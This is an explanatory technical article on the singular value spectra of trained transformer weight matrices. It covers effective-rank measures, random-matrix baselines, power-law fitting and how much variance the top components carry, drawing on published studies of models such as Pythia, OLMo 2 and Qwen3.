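# Singular value spectra of trained transformer weights, and what a few dominant components do and do not show

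## What are the principal components of a weight matrix?

Current language models run on transformers, a kind of neural network. Nearly all of a transformer's learned numbers are in weight matrices, rectangular tables whose entries change during training. Linear algebra has a standard way of splitting any matrix into simple pieces and ranking them by size, and the ranked list of sizes is the matrix's singular value spectrum. In trained transformers the sizes usually fall off smoothly, often roughly as a power law over part of the range, so the first few pieces account for more than an equal share of the matrix. Some researchers use this pattern to compress models. Others interpret it as a sign of how well training went, a map of what a model has learned, or evidence that separately trained models share a structure. But measuring how fast the sizes fall does not show whether the model's output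 depends on the large pieces, or whether their directions correspond to anything a person could name, so each of those claims needs its own evidence.

### The matrices and what they do

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention sub-layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each token separately.

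*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), a study of the spectra of three pretrained models, uses the common names for the matrices. Attention has four matrices. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much information flows from the second token to the first. The value matrix produces that information, and the attention-output matrix maps the collected result back into the block's main vector. In the feed-forward sub-layer, an up projection widens the vector, a nonlinear function is applied, and a down projection narrows the vector. Many models add a gate projection of the same shape as the up projection. Its output goes through the nonlinear function and then multiplies the up projection's output element by element.

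All seven matrices do the same arithmetic. If x is the input vector and W the matrix, the output is Wx, in some models with a constant vector added. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, and one row of W supplies the weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them, and hardly any single one is worth looking at. The singular value decomposition (SVD) regroups them into at most 4,096 pieces:

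W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one component, made up of a non-negative singular value σ_k and two vectors of length one. The right singular vector v_k is a direction among possible inputs, and the left singular vector u_k is a direction among possible outputs. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

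Each component multiplies the amount of x that lies along v_k by σ_k and places the result along u_k. The sum over all components is Wx. Geometrically, W maps the sphere of all inputs of length one to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes (Bordenave and Chafaï, 2011, *Around the circular law*).

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, and its singular values are unique. The singular vectors are also unique, up to a joint change of sign, if no two singular values are equal. If two are equal, any rotation of the corresponding pair of directions works equally well. If two are close, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions a lot, so where singular values are close together, a component's direction is much less stable than its size.

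### Share of variance

The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries of W, an identity that Bordenave and Chafaï also record. That makes it natural to ask what fraction of the total belongs to each component. The share of variance of component k is

p_k = σ_k² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 22, so the variance shares are about 73, 18, 4.5 and 4.5 percent. The first singular value is twice the second, but its share is four times as large. Squaring gives the largest singular values a bigger share of the total, so a plot of singular values looks flatter than a plot of variance shares for the same matrix.

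Despite the word "variance" in its name, p_k is only component k's share of the squared weights. It would equal the fraction of the output's variance that passes through component k if the inputs had mean zero and varied equally and independently in every direction. Real inputs to a transformer layer do not vary equally in every direction.

The shares determine how closely W can be approximated by a matrix of rank k, which takes less storage when k is small. The Eckart-Young theorem shows that the best approximation keeps the first k components and drops the others. Among all matrices of rank k or less, this one has the smallest sum of squared entry-by-entry differences from W, and that sum equals the sum of the dropped σ². In the example, keeping one component leaves an error of 6 out of 22, or 27 percent, and keeping two leaves 9 percent. The same truncation also minimizes the largest error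 on any input of length one, which equals the first singular value dropped.

The guarantee covers the entries of W. It does not account for which inputs arrive in practice, so it does not show how the model will behave. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) compares compression methods and notes that truncation minimises the error in the weights, whereas the error that matters in operation is in the layer's output on actual activations.

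### Three procedures under one name

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of data points, subtracts their mean, and finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. "PCA of the weights" may mean any of three procedures, whose results are not interchangeable.

"Principal components" often refers to the SVD of a single weight matrix. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squared singular values of W, and its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) treats the PCA eigenvalues as essentially the squares of the singular values. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an early and much-used application of random matrix theory to trained networks, uses WᵀW divided by the number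 of rows. This division scales every eigenvalue equally, so each one's share of the total stays the same. Neither calculation subtracts a mean.

PCA on a single matrix treats each row as a data point and subtracts the average row before finding the components, which can change them completely. For example, the SVD of a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) has a first component along the first coordinate, with 90 percent of the sum of squared entries, and a second along the other coordinate, with 10 percent. Subtracting the average row, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component disappears and the second accounts for everything that remains. PCA would give a different result again if it treated the columns as data points, whereas the SVD treats rows and columns alike.

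The effect of centring depends on the size of the average row. When that average is close to zero, the centred and uncentred calculations nearly agree. For activations and embeddings (the vectors a model computes from text), they often differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, centres its embeddings before measuring their spread, on the grounds that the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum. A large first component in an uncentred spectrum may therefore only reflect a shared offset. Comparing an uncentred weight spectrum with a centred activation spectrum also mixes two conventions.

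The remaining procedure compares models. It flattens the weights of each of many models, or of the same layer in each, into one long vector and runs PCA on these vectors. Each component is then a direction along which the models differ. It has as many entries as the flattened weights, and it need not have rank one when reshaped into a matrix. With n models there are at most n − 1 components, because PCA subtracts the mean. The spectrum of a single matrix does not determine whether a few such components suffice for many tasks, because that depends on how weights vary across models.

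### How many components count?

A full spectrum is a long list, and researchers often want one number for how widely the variance spreads. The ordinary rank, the count of non-zero singular values, is useless for this. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can raise it, and *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* reports that in nearly every well-trained network it examined, all the matrices had full rank. Effective-rank measures replace the count by something continuous. Two are common in this literature:

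stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

Both equal 1 for a matrix with a single component and n for a matrix with n equal singular values. The stable rank is one divided by the first component's share of the variance. Xu uses this to show that the first k components' share is at most k divided by the stable rank. If the stable rank is 100, for example, the first ten components hold at most a tenth of the variance.

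The participation ratio uses every value in the spectrum and gives the most weight to the large ones. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains it by starting from n equal eigenvalues and shrinking one of them. The ordinary rank stays at n until that eigenvalue reaches zero, while the participation ratio falls gradually from n to n − 1. The formula applies to any spectrum, and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses it on both centred activations and weight matrices, replacing the eigenvalues with squared singular values for the weight matrices.

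A further measure, which Xu and others call simply "effective rank", is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k). The name causes trouble, since some authors use "effective rank" for the stable rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out. The three measures always come in the same order, with the stable rank lowest and the entropy-based figure highest, and the gap between them can be wide:

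| Singular values | Rank | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy-based effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … (100 values) | 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| One 10 and a hundred 1s | 101 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

In the last row, one component holds half the variance and a hundred small ones share the rest. The effective rank of that matrix can correctly be given as two or twenty, depending on the definition. The entropy-based definition is more sensitive to the tail, where many of a trained weight matrix's components lie, so a claim that a matrix has low effective rank means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

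Ipsen and Saibaba show that the stable rank, unlike the rank, can increase when a column is deleted. If the matrix in the last row of the table is diagonal, removing the column that contains the 10 raises the stable rank from 2 to 100. They also show that multiplying by an invertible matrix, which preserves the rank, can push the stable rank to its maximum or minimum. In transformers, rotating the input or output coordinates of a weight matrix preserves its singular values, but rescaling individual coordinates can change them. Many models multiply each coordinate by a learned gain just before a weight matrix acts. An engineer can fold those gains into the matrix without changing the model's outputs, but the matrix's spectrum will generally change. The choice of which matrix to decompose is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

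### The spectrum of a matrix with nothing in it

Before training, a transformer's weight matrices hold random numbers, but their singular value spectra are not flat. Two random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. In a large square matrix, the small overlaps among thousands of rows add up, so the matrix stretches vectors more than average in some directions and less in others.

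The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the result. Suppose W has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ (written without an index, σ is the spread of the entries and not a singular value). As the matrix grows, its singular values fill a fixed range with sharp ends:

smallest = σ(√n − √m)  largest = σ(√n + √m)

Within the range, the squared singular values, after division by n, have the density

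ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ), with c = m/n and λ± = σ²(1 ± √c)²

With σ = 0.02, a square matrix of side 4,096 has singular values from about 0 to 2.56, and a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 has them from 0.64 to 1.92. The spectrum gets flatter as the matrix gets narrower relative to its length. Bordenave and Chafaï stress that the limit is the same for every distribution of entries with the same finite variance, so bell-shaped and uniform random weights give the same limiting curve. If the entries are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the spectrum follows a different law.

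The singular values of a random square matrix have a density shaped like a quarter circle (strictly, a quarter ellipse). In units where the average squared singular value is 1, the density is √(4 − x²)/π for x between 0 and 2. Integrating x² against this density gives a baseline for judging dominant components. The largest tenth of the singular values holds about 31 percent of the variance, and the smaller half holds about 11 percent. In a matrix of side 4,096, the top 16 components hold about 1.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent if all components were equal. Noise alone can therefore give the largest components three or four times an even share. This unevenness also puts the effective rank below the full 4,096. The density gives a stable rank of 1,024, a participation ratio of 2,048 and an entropy-based effective rank of about 2,480.

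Researchers use the law to divide a trained matrix's spectrum into a bulk, inside the Marchenko-Pastur range, and outliers beyond it. The division takes some judgement. In a finite matrix the largest singular value fluctuates about the edge, though the fluctuation shrinks as the −2/3 power of the matrix's side, a factor of 1/256 for a side of 4,096. The choice of σ matters more. Staats and colleagues calculate σ from the empirical variance of each trained matrix, because strong regularisation (a pressure towards small weights during training) has shrunk the weights of some matrices. But outliers add to that variance. If they account for a fifth of it, the calculated edge lies about 12 percent too far out, and some outliers are classed as bulk.

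A component whose singular value falls inside the bulk may still have been learned. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values of trained networks follow the statistics of random matrices, and that for most singular vectors they could not reject the hypothesis of randomness. Because only the vectors with the largest singular values deviated, they concluded that the large components may encode what the network learned. But failing to reject randomness does not establish it, and a learned direction with a modest singular value can sit among random ones without noticeably changing the overall distribution of singular values.

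A small experiment in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* shows how the measures change when outliers appear. A network with three hidden layers learned to classify small images, and the paper tracked one of its matrices, 512 by 512, through training. The spectrum began as a quarter circle and ended as one of about the same width, with several singular values outside it. The total of the squared weights hardly changed, but the largest squared singular value roughly doubled, so the stable rank fell by half. The entropy of the shares, which the paper divides by the logarithm of the rank so that a flat spectrum scores 1, fell only from about 0.92 to just under 0.91. The effective rank therefore dropped from roughly 310 components to 290. The Marchenko-Pastur law predicts the starting value of 0.92 for a random matrix of this size.

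## What do the spectra of trained transformers look like, and are they really power laws?

A transformer's weight matrices start out random, with spectra that follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Most stop following it early in pretraining. Conjecture's post *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked this change in EleutherAI's Pythia language models with between 19 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each model had 142 checkpoints, saved 1,000 training steps apart. By the first checkpoint, the spectra of the feed-forward matrices already looked like power laws, and they changed little afterwards.

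Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, timed the change more finely. They trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and two LLaMA models, with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each spectrum by the sum of its singular values to isolate its shape, then measured how much the shape changed at each step. In the smallest model, this change peaked at about 0.01 within the first 1,000 steps, while the loss on held-out text fell from about 10 to 4. The change in shape then levelled off at about 0.0001 per step, although the weights kept changing long afterward.

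Part of this contrast between weights and spectrum comes from the similarity measure. Zhang and colleagues compared each with its final state by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two proportional lists of numbers and about 0 for two unrelated weight matrices. Two lists of positive numbers in descending order, such as two spectra, always score above 0. A completely flat spectrum scores 0.85 against the spectrum of a random square matrix, so the spectrum starts much nearer its final state than the weights do. The step-by-step measure avoids this problem, but its lowest value is not zero. In a matrix of side 768, the width of the smallest model, a movement of 0.0001 is roughly 0.2 percent of the length of the normalised spectrum, and small movements in a consistent direction would add up over thousands of steps.

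The spectra of attention heads, the parallel units into which an attention sub-layer divides its matrices, do keep changing as training continues. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained the 1-billion-parameter version from scratch on budgets from 20 to 400 billion tokens, each in a separate run with a full learning-rate schedule. They also examined released checkpoints of up to 32 billion parameters that had seen 4 to 6 trillion tokens. A power-law tail had started to form in the heads' spectra after 20 billion tokens, but this was the smallest budget, so the tail may begin forming earlier. From 100 billion tokens on, the spectra also had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law describes. The peaks were also present in the 1B and 7B models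 after 4 trillion tokens and in the 13B model after 5 trillion, and the released 13B and 32B models showed the same trend.

Each head in these models has only 128 singular values per matrix. In a random 128 by 2,048 matrix, the largest singular value is about 1.7 times the smallest, so outliers are easy to spot. Fitting a curve is harder because each peak contains few values.

The spectra change little after pretraining. Borodin and colleagues trained the models further on specialised text such as mathematics, then restored the old singular values while keeping the new singular vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed the same. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also reports negligible changes in the singular values of query, key and value matrices, both after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning. The spectrum of a finished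 chat model is therefore probably close to its spectrum at the end of pretraining.

### Differences between matrices and between layers

The spectra of Pythia's feed-forward matrices came to resemble power laws, but those of its attention-output matrices stayed close to the spectra of random matrices throughout training. In the three pretrained models that Staats and colleagues studied, query matrices departed from the Marchenko-Pastur law more strongly than attention-output matrices did. Conjecture found that the spectra of query, key and value weights developed outliers and much heavier tails in some blocks than in others, and continued to do so late in training. The affected blocks differed between model sizes, with no visible pattern.

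The spectra also depend on architecture. Pythia's final spectra were closer to random than those of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that Conjecture had examined before. Pythia's first feed-forward matrices also looked different from the later ones, which was not the case in GPT-2. Conjecture suspects this is because Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward sub-layers in parallel, so its first feed-forward sub-layer works directly on the token embeddings.

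The same post has histograms of the individual weights, which are easy to confuse with spectra. In the query, key and value matrices, the histogram changed from a bell curve to a heavier-tailed shape at about step 20,000 of 140,000, and a power law never fitted it well. Singular values also depend on where each weight sits in the matrix, which a histogram ignores, so heavy tails in the histogram do not establish heavy tails in the spectrum.

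*The Spectral Lifecycle of Transformer Training* (Liu, 2026) has the most detailed record of how spectral changes during training vary with depth. Liu computed the full SVD of every weight matrix every 25 steps while training models of three sizes, from 30 to 285 million parameters. The stable rank fell first in the early layers, then in progressively later ones. The gap in stable rank between early and late layers peaked early in training and later reversed, leaving the late layers with the lower stable rank.

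The exponent of a fitted power law, by contrast, developed a lasting difference between layers. In the deeper models it was highest somewhere in the middle and lower towards both ends, and the peak moved towards the input as models got deeper. The difference grew as L^0.26, where L is the number of layers, so going from 8 layers to 36 would raise it by about half. Liu reports an R² of 0.99 for this relation, but the study covers only nine models from three families, so the value 0.26 is estimated from few points. The depth pattern appeared only in the query and key matrices, while value and output matrices lost rank evenly across layers.

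Liu concludes that rank and spectral shape contain different information about training. This follows partly from their definitions. One growing outlier can halve the stable rank, but it is only one of the dozens or hundreds of points used to fit an exponent.

Two surveys cover a wider range of networks in less detail. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), effective rank falls during training in nearly all the matrices plotted, by amounts that vary between layers. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) measured stable rank in 12 models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. The profiles were noisy, but stable rank was generally highest in the middle layers, a pattern that emerged gradually during pretraining. This is loosely consistent with Liu's peak in the middle if Liu's exponent is the usual tail exponent α, since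 a larger α means a thinner tail and a more even spectrum. However, these models are far larger than the ones Liu trained.

### The cliff at the head dimension

Plots of single attention heads often show a curve that is smooth and then drops to zero. In GPT-2 small, the drop comes after component 64 and is not caused by training.

That model represents each token by 768 numbers and has 12 heads per block. Within one head, the value matrix V_h (64 by 768) reduces the token's vector to 64 numbers. The head's part of the attention-output matrix, O_h (768 by 64), then expands those 64 numbers back to 768. To see what the head passes from one token to another, researchers multiply the two matrices together:

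M_h = O_h V_h

M_h is a 768 × 768 matrix, so it has 768 singular values. Its output is always a weighted sum of the 64 columns of O_h, so its rank is at most 64 and at least 704 of its singular values are zero. In practice, rounding errors turn these zeros into tiny numbers, and the spectrum shows a sharp drop of several orders of magnitude on a logarithmic axis. The full value and attention-output matrices have no such drop because each combines the blocks of all 12 heads.

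*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post that its author marks as work in progress, makes the same argument for the product of a head's query and key matrices. In its simulations, the product of two random matrices has a somewhat wider spectrum than the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for a single matrix, so a head whose largest singular value lies slightly beyond that law's edge may have learned nothing. In GPT-2, the heads' spectra vary a lot even within one layer. Some look random, some have one or two dominant values, and a minority, mostly in the earliest layers, fall off more like a power law.

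Anyone fitting a curve to such a product should stop at the head dimension. A fit that runs past it mostly describes the cliff.

### Telling three kinds of decay apart

A list of numbers that starts high and trails off is often described as a power law, an exponential decay, or a logarithmic decay. The three can be hard to distinguish on ordinary axes, but each becomes a straight line on a different pair of axes. The table gives an example of each, chosen so that all three equal 10 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 100.

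| Decay | Formula | Straight line when plotting | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | σ_k = C k^(−β) | log σ_k against log k | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | σ_k = C e^(−ck) | log σ_k against k | 8.1 | below 0.000000001 |
| Logarithmic | σ_k = a − b ln k | σ_k against log k | 5.5 | none (zero at k ≈ 167) |

Doubling k divides the singular value by a fixed factor under a power law, but subtracts a fixed amount under logarithmic decay. Singular values can't be negative, so the logarithmic formula must fail once k is large enough. Under exponential decay, the value is divided by a fixed factor each time k increases by one, so the values in the tail are close to zero.

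A straight stretch on log-log axes is weaker evidence of a power law than it seems. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, the first 64 take up the left half of the horizontal axis and the other 4,032 share the right. A line that seems to fit most of the plot may therefore describe fewer than 2 percent of the components. Noise can also look straight over a short range, even though its curve steepens steadily. For a large random square matrix, the average slope on these axes is about −0.08 between the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent of singular values, and about −0.43 between the top 10 percent and the top 50 percent.

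The word "exponential" is also ambiguous, since it can describe either the decay with rank or the density of the values. If the eigenvalues λ_k (the squared singular values) have an exponential density, the number of them above a level λ shrinks as e^(−λ/s), and the k-th largest is λ_k = a − s ln k, which is logarithmic decay with rank. Eigenvalues that decay exponentially with rank have a density proportional to 1/λ instead. Statistical tests that compare a power law with "an exponential" nearly always use an exponential density, so the alternative they test is logarithmic decay with rank.

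### How to test for a power law

The usual procedure comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007). Clauset and his colleagues wrote it for quantities such as city populations and earthquake intensities, and researchers apply it to the eigenvalues of a weight matrix.

Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so a test for one covers only the values above a cut-off, λ_min. The usual way to choose λ_min is to try many cut-offs, fit a power law to the values above each, and keep the cut-off that gives the closest fit.

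The exponent comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed values most probable. For n eigenvalues above the cut-off, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min)  error ≈ (α − 1)/√n

With the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a cut-off of 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so α is 1.96 with an error of 0.48. The formula gives a power-law exponent even though these eigenvalues halve at each step, which is exponential decay with rank. Clauset and colleagues warn that the estimate gives the best-fitting power law but does not show whether a power law describes the data well.

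They also show why fitting a line to a plot is a poor substitute for maximum likelihood. They generated 10,000 numbers from a true power law with an exponent of 2.5. Maximum likelihood recovered 2.50, with an error of 0.02. A least-squares line through a histogram on log-log axes gave 1.39, or 1.19 when the bins widened along the axis. A line through the ranked values, which is closest to a plot of σ_k against k, gave 2.4869. That is a good estimate, but it was off by more than forty times its reported error of 0.0003.

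Clauset and colleagues test the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the actual share of values below each level and the share that the fitted power law predicts. To judge whether the distance is too large, they draw many artificial samples from the fitted law, fit each in the same way, and count how often a sample's distance is larger than the real data's. If this happens in more than 10 percent of the samples, the power law remains plausible; otherwise they reject it.

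This check matters because the exponent alone may not be enough to tell that a matrix is noise. For a large random square matrix, the maximum-likelihood formula gives an α of about 6.5 when applied to the largest tenth of the eigenvalues. When applied to the largest half, it gives about 2.1, well inside the range of 1.5 to 3.5 that Borodin and colleagues describe as typical of trained networks. The noise is detectable from the distance, which is about 0.17 for the largest half, when chance would produce about 0.02 in a matrix of side 4,096.

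Even a plausible power law may not be the best description, so the last step compares it with other curves. For each alternative, the analyst sums the log-probabilities of the observed values under the power law and subtracts the same sum under the alternative. A clearly positive result favours the power law, a clearly negative one favours the alternative, and a result near zero is inconclusive. An exponential density is fairly easy to beat because it has a thin tail. The log-normal, a bell curve in the logarithm of the values, is much harder to beat because its density is a parabola on log-log axes, and a short piece of a wide parabola is almost straight. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the slope changes by only about 0.6 over a tenfold increase in the eigenvalues.

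The procedure assumes that the values are independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a weight matrix are not. In a random matrix, neighbouring eigenvalues repel one another, so they are spaced more evenly than independent draws would be. Chance alone then produces smaller distances from the fitted curve than the artificial samples suggest, so the test may accept curves that it should reject.

### What the fits found

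He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, applied much of this procedure to query, key and value matrices, hoping to tell from the spectrum when training could stop. They trained three small English-to-Chinese translation models, two with about 9.6 million parameters and one with 19.2 million, for 205 passes through the data. They chose each cut-off by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and fitted the exponent by maximum likelihood. They counted a matrix as heavy-tailed if the power law fitted better than an exponential density at a significance level of 0.1.

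The value matrix in the first layer of the encoder (the part of the model that reads the English sentence) had the most pronounced and most stable heavy tail, so He and colleagues based the rest of the study on it. In the largest model, its exponent was 9.92 after the first pass, 2.44 after the fiftieth and 3.13 after the two-hundredth. The corresponding rank exponents β are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.23, so the spectrum was nearly flat at first, then became much steeper, then flattened somewhat. The paper describes this matrix as heavy-tailed throughout training, but it also interprets the first-pass result as showing that no heavy tail had formed yet. A power law was fitted at that point, but its exponent was so large that calling the spectrum a power law means little.

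The exponents also depended on the cut-off. When He and colleagues let the cut-off vary, most values of α lay between 2 and 4, with some between 10 and 13 early in the largest model's training. When they fixed it at 0.1 for all three models, most values for the same weights lay between 1.8 and 2.6. A true power law would give roughly the same exponent from any cut-off within its range, so much of this difference comes from curvature in the spectrum or from noise in the choice of cut-off.

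He and colleagues did not test a log-normal. A power law that fits better than an exponential shows that the density of large eigenvalues falls off more slowly than an exponential, which is true of many other curves too. Their separate criterion for a heavy tail is even weaker. A matrix passes if the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 2/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off. Independent draws from a known power law would exceed that limit less than once in a thousand trials, so the criterion rejects very little. The models have width 400, and the largest 40 eigenvalues of a purely random 400 × 400 matrix give a distance of about 0.13, against a limit of 0.32, so even noise would pass, at least with that cut-off.

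Borodin and colleagues measured the fit at different stages of pretraining, which is a better test of whether the spectra settle into a power law. The feed-forward matrices had a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens, but the fit worsened with further training, even as the models improved. The matrices were the same size in every run, so a larger number of eigenvalues cannot explain the worse fit. If training led to a power law, the fit should have improved. The attention heads departed from a power law even more clearly, because their spectra had several peaks and a power law has none.

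None of these results shows a power law in the strict sense, where one exponent holds across the whole spectrum and the fit holds up against other curves. A power law fits the upper part of the spectrum reasonably well for feed-forward matrices after early pretraining and for the value matrix in the translation models, though none of these studies shows that a log-normal would fit worse. Conjecture's Pythia spectra are power laws only in the sense that they look fairly straight on log-log axes. The spectra of the OLMo 2 attention heads are not power laws after 100 billion tokens or more. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without its cut-off and the number of singular values above it, and exponents fitted over different ranges may not be comparable.

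## How much of the variance do a few components carry?

A fitted exponent describes how fast the singular values fall. If the same power law held for every component in the matrix, the exponent would also determine the share of variance that the top few carry. Real transformer spectra don't follow a single power law, but the calculation shows which exponents would let a few components dominate.

### From an exponent to a share

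The tail exponent α belongs to a density: near a level λ, the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α). Adding up everything above that level gives the number of eigenvalues larger than λ, which is proportional to λ^(−(α−1)) for any α above 1. For the k-th largest eigenvalue, that number is k. Solving for the eigenvalue and taking the square root gives

λ_k ∝ k^(−1/(α−1))  σ_k ∝ k^(−1/(2(α−1)))

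so the rank exponent is β = 1/(2(α−1)). A larger α means a smaller β.

Papers use at least three conventions for "the exponent", sometimes with the same letter. Some report α and some report β. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) writes the singular values as proportional to k^(−1/α), so its α equals 1/β, or 2(α−1) in the notation used here. The two versions of α are equal only at 2. A spectrum with a tail exponent α of 3 in our notation has a rank exponent β of 0.25 and an exponent of 4 in that paper's convention. Fitting the density of the singular values rather than their squares would give 5 for the same matrix.

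The variance of component k is proportional to σ_k², which under a power law is k^(−s) with s = 2β = 1/(α−1). The constant of proportionality cancels, so the share of the top r of n components is a ratio of two partial sums:

share = (1 + 2^(−s) + … + r^(−s)) / (1 + 2^(−s) + … + n^(−s))

The table applies this to a matrix with 4,096 components. Its last row is a random square matrix of the same size, for comparison.

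| α | β | First component | Top 16 | Top 41 (1 percent) | Components needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 61% | 96% | 99% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11% | 38% | 48% | about 1,680 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 5% | 9% | about 3,330 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.3% | 2% | 4% | about 3,500 |
| Random | none | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4% | about 2,090 |

When a power law has an exponent of 1.5, the top 16 components hold nearly all the variance, but when the exponent is 4, they hold little more than they would in noise. Knowing that a spectrum has "power-law decay" is therefore not enough to tell whether a few components dominate.

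At α = 2, the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k. The first 16 terms sum to 3.38 and all 4,096 sum to 8.90, so the first 16 components carry 38 percent of the variance. Each doubling after that adds just under 8 percentage points, so going from 16 components to 32 adds roughly as much variance as going from 2,048 to 4,096. A spectrum can therefore start steeply and still need about 1,680 components to reach 90 percent.

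The effect of matrix size also changes at the value 2. Below 2, the sum in the denominator converges, so the first components keep most of their share however large the matrix becomes. At 2 or above, the share of any fixed number of components shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows. The decline is slow at exactly 2, where the top 16 components hold 45 percent of the variance in a matrix with 1,024 components and 38 percent in one with 4,096.

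These figures are illustrative, because a fitted exponent covers only the upper part of a real spectrum. Suppose a power law with α = 2 fits the largest 400 of 4,096 components, and we know only that each of the rest is no larger than the 400th. If the rest are all close to zero, the top 16 hold 51 percent of the variance. If they all equal the 400th, the top 16 hold 21 percent. Any share in between is compatible with the same exponent. Another problem is that the spectra in the rows for α = 3 and 4 need more components than noise does to reach 90 percent of the variance. This happens because a pure power law that flat keeps its smallest components fairly large, whereas a random square matrix has many singular values close to zero.

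### Shares in real matrices

*Q-First* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, reports the stable rank by matrix type for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. The inverse of the stable rank is the first component's share of the variance.

| Matrix | Stable rank, trained | First component | Stable rank at initialisation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 47.6 | 2.1% | 350.7 | 0.3% |
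| Key | 44.1 | 2.3% | 258.9 | 0.4% |
| Value | 145.5 | 0.7% | 257.6 | 0.4% |

The stable ranks at initialisation almost exactly match the Marchenko-Pastur predictions for matrices of these shapes, which are 351 for the query matrix and 256 for the other two. Training increased the first component's share of the query matrix's variance about sevenfold, but only to a fiftieth. A pure power law over 1,024 components would give the first component that share at an α of about 2.8. For the value matrix, the corresponding α is about 3.9. At the trained query matrix's stable rank, the top 16 components can hold at most 34 percent of the variance.

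Capturing 99 percent of the variance in the same query and key matrices takes 918 of their 1,024 directions, compared with about 790 for a random square matrix of that size. Training has therefore increased the share of variance in the largest components without removing it from the smallest ones.

The difference between matrix types depends on how long the model trained. *Q-First* also measured a model of the same shape trained on 372 million tokens, about 3 percent of the paper's estimate of the optimal amount for that size. That model's value matrix had a stable rank of 55.9, not far from the 43.3 of its query matrix. The architecture alone therefore does not explain the large gap between the value and query matrices in the released model.

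*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) has the most complete figures for attention heads. Lee decomposed the product of each head's query and key matrices in five models and published the cumulative shares for the median head. The table also includes a calculated baseline, which is the first component's share for random query and key matrices of the same shapes.

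| Model | Components per head | First component | First component, random | Top 10 | Components needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 5% | 3.2% | 33% | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 6% | 2.5% | 42% | 38 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 4% | 1.3% | 25% | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 4% | 1.5% | 27% | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 4% | 1.2% | 29% | 66 |

No small group of components dominates these spectra, but Lee overstates this by describing them as flat in every case. A flat spectrum would need 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128, to reach 90 percent of the variance, while Mistral-7B's median head needs just over half of its 128. GPT-2 is the closest to its random baseline. The post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* found the same pattern with a different measure, the participation ratio, which is near the random value for most GPT-2 heads and lower in larger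 models, including the larger Pythia models.

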